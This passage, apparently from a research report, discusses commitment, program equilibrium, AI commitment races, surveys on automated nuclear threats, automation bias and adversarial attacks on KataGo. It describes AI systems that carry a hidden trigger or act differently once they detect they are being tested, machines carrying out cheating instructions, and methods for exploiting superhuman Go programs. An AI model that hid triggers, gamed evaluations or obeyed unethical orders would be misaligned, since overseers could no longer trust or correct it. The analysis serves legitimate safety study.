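Even publishing a machine's instructions may not commit its owner if the owner can change them later. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that employers announced in public but could renegotiate in secret. The announcements could still work as commitments in some games, depending on how each agent's best move depended on the other's and how much the rival's moves mattered to the employer. Secretly updating a weapon's software is probably easier than renegotiating a contract, so this problem is likely to be worse for machines.

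### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe. Schelling's alternative was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government stays in a crisis that might get out of hand. Its leader only has to hold out a little longer and never has to choose war.

Let the prize be worth 10, let a disaster cost 100, and let *r* be the probability of disaster in each round of the crisis. A side that quits gets nothing. If A expects B to quit after one more round, staying is worth

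10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*

on average. This is positive as long as *r* is below 10/110, or about 9%. If A thinks B is only 50% likely to quit at that point, and plans to quit itself otherwise, the limit drops to just under 5%.

Often neither side knows who will quit first. There is then an equilibrium in which both quit at random. At the start of each round, each side decides whether to stay, and if both stay they run the risk *r*. Let *s* be the chance that a side quits in a given round. Each is willing to choose at random only if staying is worth the same as quitting, so 10*s* − 100*r*(1 − *s*) must equal zero. This gives the following results:

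| Risk of disaster per round | Chance that each side quits in a round | Average number of risky rounds | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 47 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 9% | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.8 | 3.8% |

Making each round fifty times safer does not make the crisis safer, because both sides hold out for longer. More reliable machines could have the same disappointing effect if both sides knew about the improvement. (There are also equilibria in which one side quits immediately and nothing goes wrong.)

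In Schelling's kind of crisis, the risk comes from people losing control, through panic, misunderstanding or a broken chain of command. A programmed rule could add a precise risk, such as a machine that fires with a probability of 15% in each round until the rival withdraws. Suppose the prize is worth 30 to A and 10 to B, and each side loses 100 if a machine fires. The highest risk A would accept to win the prize is 30/130, or 23%, and the highest B would accept is 10/110, or 9%. If A sets its machine to 15%, B withdraws before the first risky round, even if it expects A to give way after that round. A wins without running the risk, provided that B believes the machine is set to 15%. If each side wrongly thinks it is the more determined, and both set their machines to 15%, the chance that at least one machine fires in the first round is 28%.

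A precise risk may also be less believable. Somebody chose the machine's 15% and may be able to change it to zero, whereas a leader cannot simply order frightened officers to be calm. B would learn little by waiting, because a machine with a real 5% chance of firing in each round would more likely than not go 13 rounds without firing. To be believed, A would have to let B inspect the program and show that nobody could alter it. Theory cannot settle how B would react to such a threat, so researchers have used surveys to study how people respond to automated nuclear threats.

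### Programs that read each other's code

Inspecting a rival's program can support promises as well as threats. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each by cooperating. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that players submit programs instead of moves:

1. A and B each write a program.
2. A computer gives each program the text of the other.
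3. Each program uses that text to decide whether to cooperate or defect.
4. The players score according to the usual table.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two players' programs are textually identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each scores 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Defecting would still be the best reply to any fixed move, but A's move depends on which program B submits. The punishment happens in the same round as the offence, so cooperation doesn't rely on future rounds and backward induction can't rule it out.

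Programs of this kind can support much the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows in repeated games, including some very unfair ones. In an interview, Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of one player that always cooperates and another that cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first would average 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 1 point.

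Cooperation based on matching text breaks down easily. An extra space in one program makes both programs defect. Both also defect if one programmer writes "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes the same rule as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two defence ministries working separately would almost never write identical programs, so they would have to agree on the text beforehand.

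### Cooperation without identical code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of matching text. The simplest program of this kind searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two such programs cooperate when they meet, although the problem looks circular because each one's move depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that, for any statement *P*, if one can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", one can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. This reasoning proves that conditional, so by Löb's theorem *P* has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

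Differences in spacing and wording between the two programs no longer matter, and an opponent cannot exploit the program by defecting against it. A real computer cannot search through every possible proof, but the mathematician Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that searching up to a sufficient length is enough. The designer has to make the program search for a proof that the other cooperates, because the same logic works with the two moves swapped, as Oesterheld pointed out in the interview with Filan. Two programs that each defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, will both defect.

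*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving anything about it. Two copies that always did this would simulate each other for ever, so the program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two copies play each other with *ε* at 5%, the chain of simulations has 20 levels on average before one program cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies the cooperation it sees one level down, so both players cooperate.

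This is similar to tit-for-tat, but in a single round. When *ε* is 5%, an opponent that always defects averages 1.2 points, compared with 3 for one that cooperates. With these payoffs, an opponent gains nothing by defecting, even occasionally, as long as *ε* is at most one third. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a game with a smaller temptation to defect. It also proves that the simulating program and the main proof-based ones cooperate with each other, so rivals would not have to choose the same method.

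Simulation is harder with three players, because each program might have to simulate two others, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With *ε* at 5%, every simulation would start 1.9 more on average, and the process might never end. In their solution, all the programs use the same sequence of random numbers to coordinate when the simulations stop. To use this solution, the United States, Russia and China would need a source of random numbers that all three trusted. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that matching text can.

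### Whether rival armed forces could do this

All these results assume that each side can read or run the other's program, that this program is the one in control, and that nobody can override it later. Rival armed forces seem far from meeting these conditions.

Rivals have good reasons to hide their code. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms do not reveal how their programs work because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. A military rival with a copy of an air-defence program could try millions of inputs until it found one that made the program hold fire. A government might reveal only a small part of its code, such as a rule against firing without a second confirmation. But this rule would depend on reports from sensors that remained secret, so the rival still could not tell when the weapon would fire.

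Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, are especially hard to read. A large network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a rival could have all of them without knowing what the network would do in a crisis. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. Running the network is easier, but shows only how it responds to the inputs the rival tries. A state could train its network to cooperate unless it received a secret signal, which the rival's tests would probably not include. A sufficiently capable system might also detect a simulation and behave differently in a real crisis.

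Inspectors would next have to confirm that the weapon was running the program they had approved. A digital fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but the rival would own the computer that reported the fingerprint and might have tampered with it. The weapon might also receive commands from a second computer that the inspectors never saw.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer steer, but a program that commits one missile battery leaves the government with other weapons and a chain of command that can issue new orders.

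Software agents that trade with each other, or contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, fit the theory more closely. Experiments in which language models write programs for such games can show whether machines find these equilibria, but not whether armed forces would reveal their code. Partial openness might still help. Oesterheld mentioned that constitutions, laws and fixed policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists, already reveal something about how governments will act.

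### The race to commit first

If the first side to commit itself wins, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this haste could be dangerous among AI systems that choose purely by expected consequences. Such a system gives in to any credible threat it knows about, unless it worries enough about its reputation, so its rivals gain by making threats early. It can protect itself by committing, before it learns of a threat, not to give in. Both sides may therefore commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand, so they are locked into war when they meet years later.

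*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, describes a related danger in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Faster verification would reduce this danger if the timing were random. Suppose each side in chicken installs its machine on a random day within a 100-day period, unless it has already verified that the other side has one. The chance that both install machines is 19% if verification takes ten days and 2% if it takes one day. But sides that are racing do not choose days at random, and if both install on the first possible day, they crash however fast verification is.

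The race is not inevitable, because the decision to install a machine is much like a game of chicken. A side gains if it alone installs one, but both lose heavily if both do. Two careful governments might therefore choose not to install them. The danger is greater if one wrongly believes it is well ahead. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, and the proposed solutions are also uncertain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, suggested that a superintelligent system could avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

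Commitments can be flexible. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two AI systems can make partial commitments first and add to them as they learn more. They can also make a demand depend on the other side's program. One system might refuse for a while to receive information about its rival's commitments. In a game of chicken, if driver B knows that driver A cannot see B throw away the steering wheel, B gains nothing by doing so. However, if both systems refuse information at the same time, neither will learn of the other's commitment until it is too late.

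### Limiting the damage when demands clash

Rivals could also try to make incompatible commitments less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs with a renegotiation clause. The programs first work out what would happen if both sides made their usual demands. If both clauses name the same alternative, and it would be better for both sides than that result, the programs choose it. Otherwise they keep to their usual demands.

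In the territorial dispute from Fearon's model, fighting was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both clauses could replace the war with a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of getting the whole territory, equal to its chance of winning the war. Without any fighting, the lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

A government might fear that the clause would weaken its position, because a rival may demand more when a clash would do less harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player is certain the other's program will not punish it for including such a clause, that player does at least as well with some version of the clause as without one. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to accept a fallback that gives it the least it could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without making the other worse off. In their example, two AI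 assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different times, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Both assistants can safely name the third time as a fallback.

The assumption about punishment is reasonable for programs that players submit once and at the same time, but more doubtful for states, which can watch each other's policies for years and raise their demands in response.

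Surrogate goals are meant to redirect threats towards something harmless. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Oesterheld with proposing the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann with first publishing it a year later. For example, a state could build a negotiating machine that gave slightly more weight to an empty island than to a city. A rival seeking concessions would then do best to threaten the island, and the machine would concede about as readily as it would have for the city. If bargaining failed and the rival carried out its threat, it would destroy only the island.

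The rival would have to believe that the machine's owner, who does not care about the island, would not overrule the machine. A surrogate goal would also not prevent a surprise attack on the state's missiles, because bombing the island would not help an attacker disarm the state.

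## Experiments with people who face or rely on machines

In a game of chicken, a driver who installs a machine that never swerves gains from it only if the other driver believes it won't swerve and gives way. Game theory predicts what a rational rival would do, but real voters and prime ministers may react differently. As far as anyone knows, no government has tried to coerce a rival by putting a computer in charge of launching its nuclear weapons, so researchers have put invented crises to voters, politicians and security professionals. They have also studied whether people check the advice of a machine on their own side, and whether they behave differently once it acts for them.

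### An automated threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

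Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to be more believable, and therefore more effective, because it makes it harder for Putin to back down. They first ran the experiment with 800 members of the public in September 2023. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. In October 2024 they used the revised text with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both the automated and the ordinary threat in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

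| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses Putin's line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, whichever version they read.

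The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well, because they found the automated threat no more believable but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was designed to test a different mechanism. In the game of chicken, an MP's decision should depend on the 39% estimate, not on how sure the MP is of it.

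The result might also be partly luck. If automation made no difference to MPs, a gap this large would still appear about 2% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes on the MPs, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold for significance from 5% to about 1.7%, so the finding is borderline.

It is also unclear how literally to take the estimates. An MP who really believed in a 39% chance of nuclear attack and still favoured air strikes would have to value defending Estonia almost two-thirds as much as avoiding that attack (0.39/0.61). Some MPs may do so, and those in favour of strikes may have given lower estimates than the rest. But many people probably give such percentages loosely.

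The wording may exaggerate the effect of automation. Putin's basic threat is to respond if NATO *uses* aircraft against his troops, while the automated system also responds if NATO *deploys* aircraft. A broader trigger makes a launch more likely whether a person or a computer controls the launch.

### Fear of accidents and the cost of making threats

The public's fear of accidents could help or hurt a government that makes an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a seemingly accident-prone machine might persuade a rival to back down. But their question was about the risk of a mistaken launch even if NATO did not cross the line. That risk gives NATO a reason to yield only if Russia would then turn the machine off. If Russia would leave it running for years, NATO would face the danger either way.

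Specialists seem closer to the public than to the MPs on this point. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, in which a large majority of 85 experts from around the world thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey measures expert opinion rather than the risk itself, and the experts were answering a broader question than the MPs.

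Schwartz and Horowitz also expected an automated threat to provoke a backlash, in which the British public would see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference between the automated and ordinary threats on any of the three measures. This may be because an explicit nuclear threat of either kind already alarmed people. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compares the automated threat with an ambiguous one that never mentions nuclear use, and does find a backlash. A government that makes nuclear threats may thus push its rivals to rearm, but automating the threat seems to add little to that effect.

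The participants knew that the machine existed and was on, which a real government would struggle to find out. Without that confirmation, they would have had reason to doubt the threat. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to an automated threat once they accept it as real, which is probably the most favourable case for the side making the threat.

### Crisis games with security professionals

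In the crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023, 29 players took the side of a fictional nuclear power called Green State. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was in a dispute with Green's ally over maritime territory. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so it escalated whatever the players did, first to limited missile strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks. One group of players received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much Purple relied on it.

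This difference had no observable effect on the players' overall strategy. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. The groups did not differ significantly in the average forcefulness of their choices or in their later estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But after Purple's widespread attacks, the players who did not know its AI capabilities chose a significantly more forceful conventional response. They argued that hitting harder would end the fighting.

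CSIS takes the two groups' similar strategies as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot really support this conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed in what they knew about that AI. CSIS itself recommends adding a group whose rival has no AI.

The game was also too small to detect anything but very large effects. With 29 players in two groups, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if something like 30% of one group and 80% of the other made a particular choice. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have swayed several answers. The same weaknesses apply to the finding about forceful responses, which is one significant result among several tests. That finding does fit a pattern in the opening round, where 60% of the choices by players who lacked the estimate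 were moderately forceful, compared with 36% among those who had it. CSIS interprets this as probing, in which players try to provoke a reaction to find out what the rival's systems can do.

Some players worried that Purple's warning algorithms would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. Others replied that an algorithm trained on past crises would treat war as unlikely, because most crises do not end in war. That would be reassuring if designers trained the system on data with a realistic frequency of attacks. But if they trained a launch detector on simulated attacks, its training data may include far more attacks than have ever happened.

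RAND's 2020 wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which seems to contradict Schwartz and Horowitz's finding that removing people can strengthen a threat. This may be because the people removed have different roles. A patrol ship without a crew has nobody on board whose death would oblige its owner to respond, whereas a launch system without a human decision-maker leaves its owner less able to back out. However, RAND also reports that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, which is hard to reconcile with its suggestion that crewed systems deter better. A single exploratory game cannot resolve these differences. RAND's expectation that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, is also a judgement that still needs testing.

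The experiments also produced conflicting results about the effects of uncertainty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that uncertainty about a machine made MPs more cautious, while in the CSIS games it seems to have made players bolder. The MPs were deciding whether to cross a line under a nuclear threat, whereas Green State had already suffered heavy attacks and was deciding how hard to hit back. An experiment that varied both the situation and the uncertainty would help explain the difference.

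### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Automation bias also matters for the side using the machine, because an officer who just follows the machine adds no independent check. The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement when the machine is more reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

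The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with some of these features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

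People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

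Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to defer to an adviser with extensive testing. The researchers had arranged for the adviser to be wrong about half the time, so some participants went wrong by believing what the researchers had told them rather than by ignoring the evidence in front of them. Participants who were unsure of their own ability provide better evidence that a background in AI helps. Their accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

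### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers may treat machine advice differently than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
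| Changed their answer after any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser had extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while testing made little difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public tended to agree.

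The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, about twice the figures in its main discussion, and the paper does not explain the gap. The cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures, so that finding probably holds even if the exact rates are uncertain.

The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues calculated it from 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which each group received AI advice. These totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The figures for automation bias do not have this problem, because participants can switch to the AI's wrong answer only if they first gave a different one. If anything, those figures understate automation bias, because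 they include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's switched to the wrong identification, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because in their analysis neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the other group in that they were mostly men, attended a single American institution and answered three years later. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to assign it at random.

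Even the cadets' rate of deference could matter a great deal in a warning system. In the earlier example with 1,000 false alarms in a million periods, an officer who checked every alarm independently passed on 50, and a confirmed alarm had a 65% chance of being real. If the officer makes the same check but gives in to the machine in 8.3% of disagreements, as the cadets did, about 129 false alarms reach the leader, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to 42%. At the public's rate of 18.2%, 223 get through and the chance falls to 30%. These rates come from a task with aircraft silhouettes, not missile warnings, so the figures only illustrate how sensitive the check is to modest deference.

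The real rate could be higher, because a machine that is usually right gives its users little practice in spotting its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft experiments, may keep people unusually alert.

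### How delegation changes the person who delegates

Handing a decision to a machine can also change what people want done. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which a group must raise enough money to avert a shared disaster. For example, suppose six players have 40 units each and must contribute 120 in total. If they fall short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they have kept. If all six give 20, each keeps 20 for certain and nobody gains by giving less, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no single player can reach the target alone.

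Domingos and colleagues found that people cooperated more when an artificial agent played on their behalf, yet participants expected agents to contribute less than people. This pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In the example, a player who expects the other five to give 17 units each can make up the difference by giving 35 and keep 5, slightly more than the 4 they would keep on average by giving nothing. A player who expects only 16 each does better by giving nothing. Delegation might therefore make governments more cooperative while leading their rivals to expect less cooperation, and the rivals' expectations could decide the outcome.

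In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

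An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested more cheating when they could set a broad goal or supply training examples instead of explicitly telling the machine to cheat. This happened whether or not they had chosen to delegate. A commander who asks a targeting system for "maximum effect" might similarly get an attack that he would have hesitated to order explicitly.

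If delegation makes aggression easier on the conscience, even a small change in scruples could make attacks much more common. In the simplified version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government bore a private loss from attacking, anywhere between 0 and 29, and 10% of governments attacked. If delegation reduced every government's private loss by a quarter, 36% would attack. If it reduced the loss by a third, all of them would, because too few reluctant governments would remain to stop the spread of fear. This is conjecture, because no experiment described here measured such a reduction among leaders.

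The results on cooperation and cheating conflict less than they seem to. In the collective-risk game, contributing may serve a player's own interest if others contribute too. In the cheating tasks, people earned more by being dishonest. Delegation may help people both to follow a sensible plan and to avoid responsibility for an unethical one. Delegating missile defence could have either effect, depending on what a state's leaders want and how precisely they have to specify it.

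### From participants to leaders

None of the participants in these experiments risked death, and they had only minutes to think about an imaginary country's problems. Even modest stakes can change behaviour, as they did in the centipede game. The experiments do not show whether a leader who might lose a city would be more careful than a survey respondent, or more frightened and more eager to strike first.

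The results also depend on the choices participants are given. The British participants could only say how far they supported or opposed crossing Putin's line. The CSIS players could choose from a range of diplomatic and other responses, and both groups of CSIS players looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to the rival's leaders. Real governments can also consult allies, send private messages or try to sabotage the machine. An experiment without these options may exaggerate how often an automated threat would force a retreat.

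Whether ordinary people are a good substitute for leaders depends on the question. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites generally respond to experimental changes in the same way as the public. The MPs in their own experiment are a partial exception, since automation did not affect the MPs' estimates of deliberate or accidental nuclear use. The public's views also matter because leaders worry about them. In experiments, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

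The aircraft task is closer to a real job, since junior personnel do identify aircraft with the help of software. It is a better guide to how an operator might handle a machine's advice than to how a president would. Even for operators, the organisation's rules may matter more than individual judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no operator is biased.

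## Experiments with machines in abstract games

A system that gives cadets right and wrong answers at random tests them less severely than a real enemy would. An enemy would look for situations in which the machine fails and try to create them. The board game Go is useful for measuring how much damage this can do, because the best Go programs are far stronger than people and researchers can play them thousands of times.

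### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score by surrounding territory and capture enemy groups by enclosing them completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries possible continuations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began by playing random moves against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so training did not push it to imitate its opponent. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

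The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary with about 14% of KataGo's computing. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The table shows how the new adversary did against the strongest version of KataGo at the time.

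| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones, so the estimate would have given an operator no warning.

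People can use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The weakness is also a correlated error, shared by different programs. Without further training, the adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Those rates are low, but very high for a player that loses to amateurs. Human players have since beaten several more programs by using the ring. Separate teams built these programs but used similar training methods, so a second program would have been a poor check on the first.

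### Why average strength gives no guarantee

A program's average failure rate is the sum of *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ over all kinds of situation, where *w*ᵢ is how often situation *i* arises and *e*ᵢ is how often the program fails in it. If the average is *ē*, all that follows for any one situation is that

*e*ᵢ ≤ *ē* / *w*ᵢ.

If a dangerous kind of ring arises in one game in 100,000 and always makes the program lose, it adds only 0.001 percentage points to the program's average rate of defeat, which no one would notice. An adversary that can steer every game into such a ring raises *w*ᵢ to 1, and the program loses every time. Self-play makes the problem worse because two copies of the same program seldom build such rings, so they get little practice at handling them.

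Testing a machine on simulated crises leaves the same gap, because a rival can choose a crisis unlike any of the simulated ones.

This result may not carry over to war, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, which a military rival could do only with a captured or commercially available system. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. However, a real enemy has more ways to confuse a machine than a Go player, who can only place stones or pass. It can jam radios, paint decoys and move troops at night.

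### Three defences and their failures

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08% of its training games. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to stop it. In the other, they trained a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. They then trained a fresh adversary against each defended program, with these results at 65,536 positions per move:

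| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

All three adversaries used a variation of the ring. The variations seem slight to a human player and are no harder to handle than the original, but the programs did not apply what they had learned about one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. An adversary using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

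The defences partly worked. Each trained program could reliably stop the attacks it had already met, and attacks became harder to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Searching more positions also helped. One new adversary beat the program trained through all nine rounds in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for the December 2023 version, against which the win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 positions to 27% at 65,536. An armed force that shortened its machines' searches to react faster would lose some of this protection.

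In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now judges the vast majority of ring positions correctly. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because the stones around a ring can vary in more ways than training examples can cover. He says people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, when many experts had thought that even one win would be a success. Shin remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A program that learned against an equally strong opponent is unlikely to try a trick that such an opponent would see through, even if a person might fall for it.

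### Being hard to exploit and being a good partner

The usual measure of this sort of weakness is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win against a player than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, but also gains nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock.

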